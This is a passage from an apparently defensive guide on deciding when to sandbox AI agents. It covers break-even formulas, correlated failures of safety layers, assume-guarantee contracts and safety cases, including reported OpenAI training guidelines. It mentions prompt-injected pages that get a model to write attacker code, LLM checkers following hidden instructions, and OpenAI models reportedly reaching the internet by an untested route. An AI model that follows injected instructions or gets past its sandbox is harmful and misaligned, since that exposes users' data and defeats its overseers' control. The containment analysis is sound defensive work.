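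Leaving out a needed sandbox can also cost far more than adding an unnecessary one. The unnecessary sandbox wastes at most $50,000 a year in the main example. If p is really 20%, going without the sandbox raises the expected yearly cost by $850,000.

The formula doesn't account for risk aversion. A company that would go bankrupt after a $5 million loss may reasonably buy a sandbox even if p is below the threshold, just as people buy fire insurance. The formula also assumes that adding the sandbox doesn't change p, which can overstate the sandbox's benefit. Suppose an owner with a 5% yearly risk adds a sandbox that stops nine attacks in ten, then feels safe enough to let the agent read far more of the web. If p rises to 50% as a result, the yearly probability of a loss is still 5% (0.5 × 0.1).

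The same calculation can be used to decide whether a stronger sandbox is worth its extra cost. Suppose a microVM would lower q from 0.1 to 0.01 for another $50,000 a year. It would stop a further 9% of attacks, so p would have to exceed 50,000 / (5,000,000 × 0.09), or about 11%, to justify the upgrade. That is ten times the probability needed to justify the first sandbox.

### Working with ranges

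An owner can compare a threshold with a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use in nuclear power and aerospace, is a systematic way to do this. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) proposes a version in which assessors identify the ways an AI system could cause harm and assign each one a likelihood band and a severity band. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each band, then combine the results in a report card.

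For the assistant that reads web pages and runs Python, assessors might estimate a 20% to 100% chance that an attacker's page reaches it during a year, and a 10% to 100% chance that such pages get the model to write the attacker's program. Without a sandbox, the yearly probability of arbitrary code execution is then 2% to 100%. If each such event would cause the full loss, the whole range is above the 1.1% threshold, so the assessors can recommend a sandbox without narrowing the range. They would need more evidence to decide on the microVM upgrade, because its 11% threshold falls inside the range.

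The written assumptions are useful in themselves, because a colleague who disagrees with the 20% can see where it came from. The assessment also makes it possible to compare code execution with other risks that compete for the budget. But the bands for an attacker depend much more on judgement than those for a power station valve, because the valve has a record of past failures, while an attacker chooses when and how to attack. A combined estimate can hide how much depends on judgement. Multiplying the midpoints of the two bands, 60% and 55%, gives 33%, which seems to justify the microVM even though the ranges don't show whether it is justified.

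### Layers that fail together

In the microVM calculation, we assumed that it would stop nine in ten of the attacks that get past the first sandbox. The actual share depends on how correlated the two layers' failures are.

Suppose two layers each fail against 1% of attacks, and an attack does damage only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both layers fail against 0.01% of attacks. If all the failures have the same cause, both layers fail against the same 1%, and the second layer adds no protection. Without evidence about how the failures are related, the owner can't claim that fewer than 1% of attacks would do damage.

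Real layers are probably somewhere in between. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each layer's failures, it defeats both layers in 0.1% of attacks. Independent failures add about 0.008%, bringing the total to roughly 0.11%, about 11 times the rate for fully independent layers. A third layer vulnerable to the same cause would barely help, because that cause would still defeat all three in 0.1% of attacks.

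When adding a layer, the owner should look for one that relies on different software, different credentials and, if possible, different people from the existing layers, because a single failure may defeat layers that share them. A container and a system-call filter both depend on the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw may defeat both. An attacker who steals an administrator's password may be able to turn off both a virtual machine and a firewall. Two checks that use language models may both follow the same hidden instructions.

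Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, set out a more formal way to combine layers. They give each layer a contract, under which the layer provides a stated property with a certain probability as long as its assumptions hold. One layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home:

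1. The first layer checks the plan against the user's request and the home's rules, and rejects visits during rest hours.
2. The second checks the current surroundings, and blocks a room that is closed for a medical procedure.
3. The third controls movement, and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single check can't replace all three because the information they need becomes available at different times. A plan can satisfy every rule and still become unsafe when someone steps in front of the robot. The argument is convincing for robots, but a tool that only does arithmetic has no changing surroundings to check, so it may not need all three checks.

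The robot is safe only if all three layers work, so none of them serves as a backup for another. If each works 99% of the time, all three work together at least 97% of the time, however their failures are related. The figure is 97.03% if the failures are independent and 99% if they always coincide. Shared causes of failure therefore make the robot safer, but they make a sandbox with two layers that back each other up less safe. Before combining the failure rates, an engineer has to establish whether damage requires one failure or several.

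Another of the paper's formulas starts with the 97% and adds, for each pair of layers, the probability that both fail. Bensalem and colleagues present the result as a lower bound, but it can be too high because the formula doesn't subtract the probability that all three layers fail together. If three layers always fail on the same 1% of runs, the formula gives 100% instead of 99%.

Bensalem and colleagues' exact formula multiplies the probability that the first layer works by the probability that each later layer works given the earlier ones, much like the equation for damage. They acknowledge that standard statistical methods can't yet estimate these probabilities for an agent, partly because each of its steps depends on the previous ones.

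Contracts that state what a sandbox control guarantees, and under what assumptions, can be useful before anyone has estimated the risk. For example, a network rule might guarantee that code in the sandbox can't reach the internet, assuming that the package server doesn't forward its requests. Writing down that assumption would give an engineer something specific to test.

### Safety cases

A safety case presents the whole argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

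The main claim in a safety case for a code interpreter might be that one customer's program can't read another customer's files. Three supporting claims could be that each customer's code runs in its own microVM, that no microVM contains another customer's data or keys, and that the permitted connections don't lead to either. An engineer can support each claim with a configuration file, a test or a proof. The engineer assumes that the model will write a hostile program, so nobody has to estimate how often it does. The owner still has to judge how likely the microVM is to have a flaw.

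In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include attacking the sandbox with saved versions of the model in training, testing every service the model could contact, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Testing these services addresses the kind of route OpenAI's models used to reach the internet in July.

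The guidelines also cover how the safety case is reviewed. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that someone outside the group that wrote the case looks for holes in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone discovers a new vulnerability that could invalidate the case, OpenAI has to start its plan for pausing the affected runs. This last rule could work well for any sandbox, because passing earlier tests offers little protection against a newly discovered flaw.

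OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training, not the products customers use. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises them but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on a list of known risks. A safety case for a sandbox has the same weakness, because nobody can provide evidence about a route they haven't thought of. The dissenting review should reduce the number of missed routes but can't rule out others.

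### Requirements for five systems

An owner can set basic requirements by assuming that an attacker controls the model's output and asking what that output can reach, which differs greatly between products.

| System | Worst-case assumption | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Display-only chat | The attacker writes the reply | An interface that can't run any part of it |
| Fixed tools | The attacker chooses the tool and its arguments | Strict checks on arguments, and few permissions for each tool |
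| Code interpreter | The attacker writes the program | A disposable sandbox for each user, with no keys and no network access by default |
| Coding agent with credentials | The attacker writes the commands and can use the agent's keys | A sandbox, narrow keys, and approval for irreversible actions |
| Inference host | The attacker writes the text that the engine parses | Prompt updates, few features, and isolation from the tools |

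A display-only chat product doesn't need a sandbox for tools. Every attack would bypass the sandbox by going through the browser or the inference engine, so q would be 1 in the threshold formula. No value of p could then justify the cost. The owner should spend the money on encoding the output correctly. A browser rule that blocks unexpected scripts would help if the encoding has a mistake.

Fixed tools need a sandbox only if their code is too complicated to review. A tool that looks up an order can reject anything that isn't an order number and use a database account that can only read the orders table. An engineer can check every function that receives the number. If a tool passes the model's text to a large library that can interpret it as code, that kind of review is unrealistic, and the owner should treat the tool as a code interpreter.

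A code interpreter almost always needs a sandbox, because it normally runs whatever program it is given, including an attacker's. NVIDIA recommends isolating each execution to limit the harm to one user or session. How strong the isolation should be depends on what else is on the machine. If 1,000 customers share a host and a breach would cost $5,000 for each of them, the total loss of $5 million could justify a microVM or a user-space kernel. For an analyst who uses the interpreter only on her own tables, the loss might be $5,000. A $50,000 sandbox would make no sense for her, but an ordinary container that costs $100 a year would be worth buying if p exceeded about 2%.

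The owner of a coding agent with credentials should restrict those credentials before strengthening the sandbox, because even a perfect sandbox can't stop an attack that uses credentials the agent is allowed to use. For example, the owner could limit a credential to one project for one hour, and require a person to approve any command that publishes software or deletes data. Where possible, the owner should also keep credentials out of any session that reads text from outsiders. OpenAI likewise relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and gives more weight to the model's alignment and other system controls as models gain broader access.

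The inference host needs its own protection whether or not the product has tools. Besides restricting the host's connections and permissions, the owner can turn off parsers that the product doesn't use and install security updates quickly. If these measures cost $10,000 a year, a breach would cost $20 million, and 30% of attacks would still succeed, the measures pay for themselves when the chance of a breach without them is above about 0.07% a year. To justify skipping them, the owner would have to be more than 99.9% sure that nobody will exploit the engine that year. The eval call in vLLM's parser is a good reason to doubt that anyone can be that sure.
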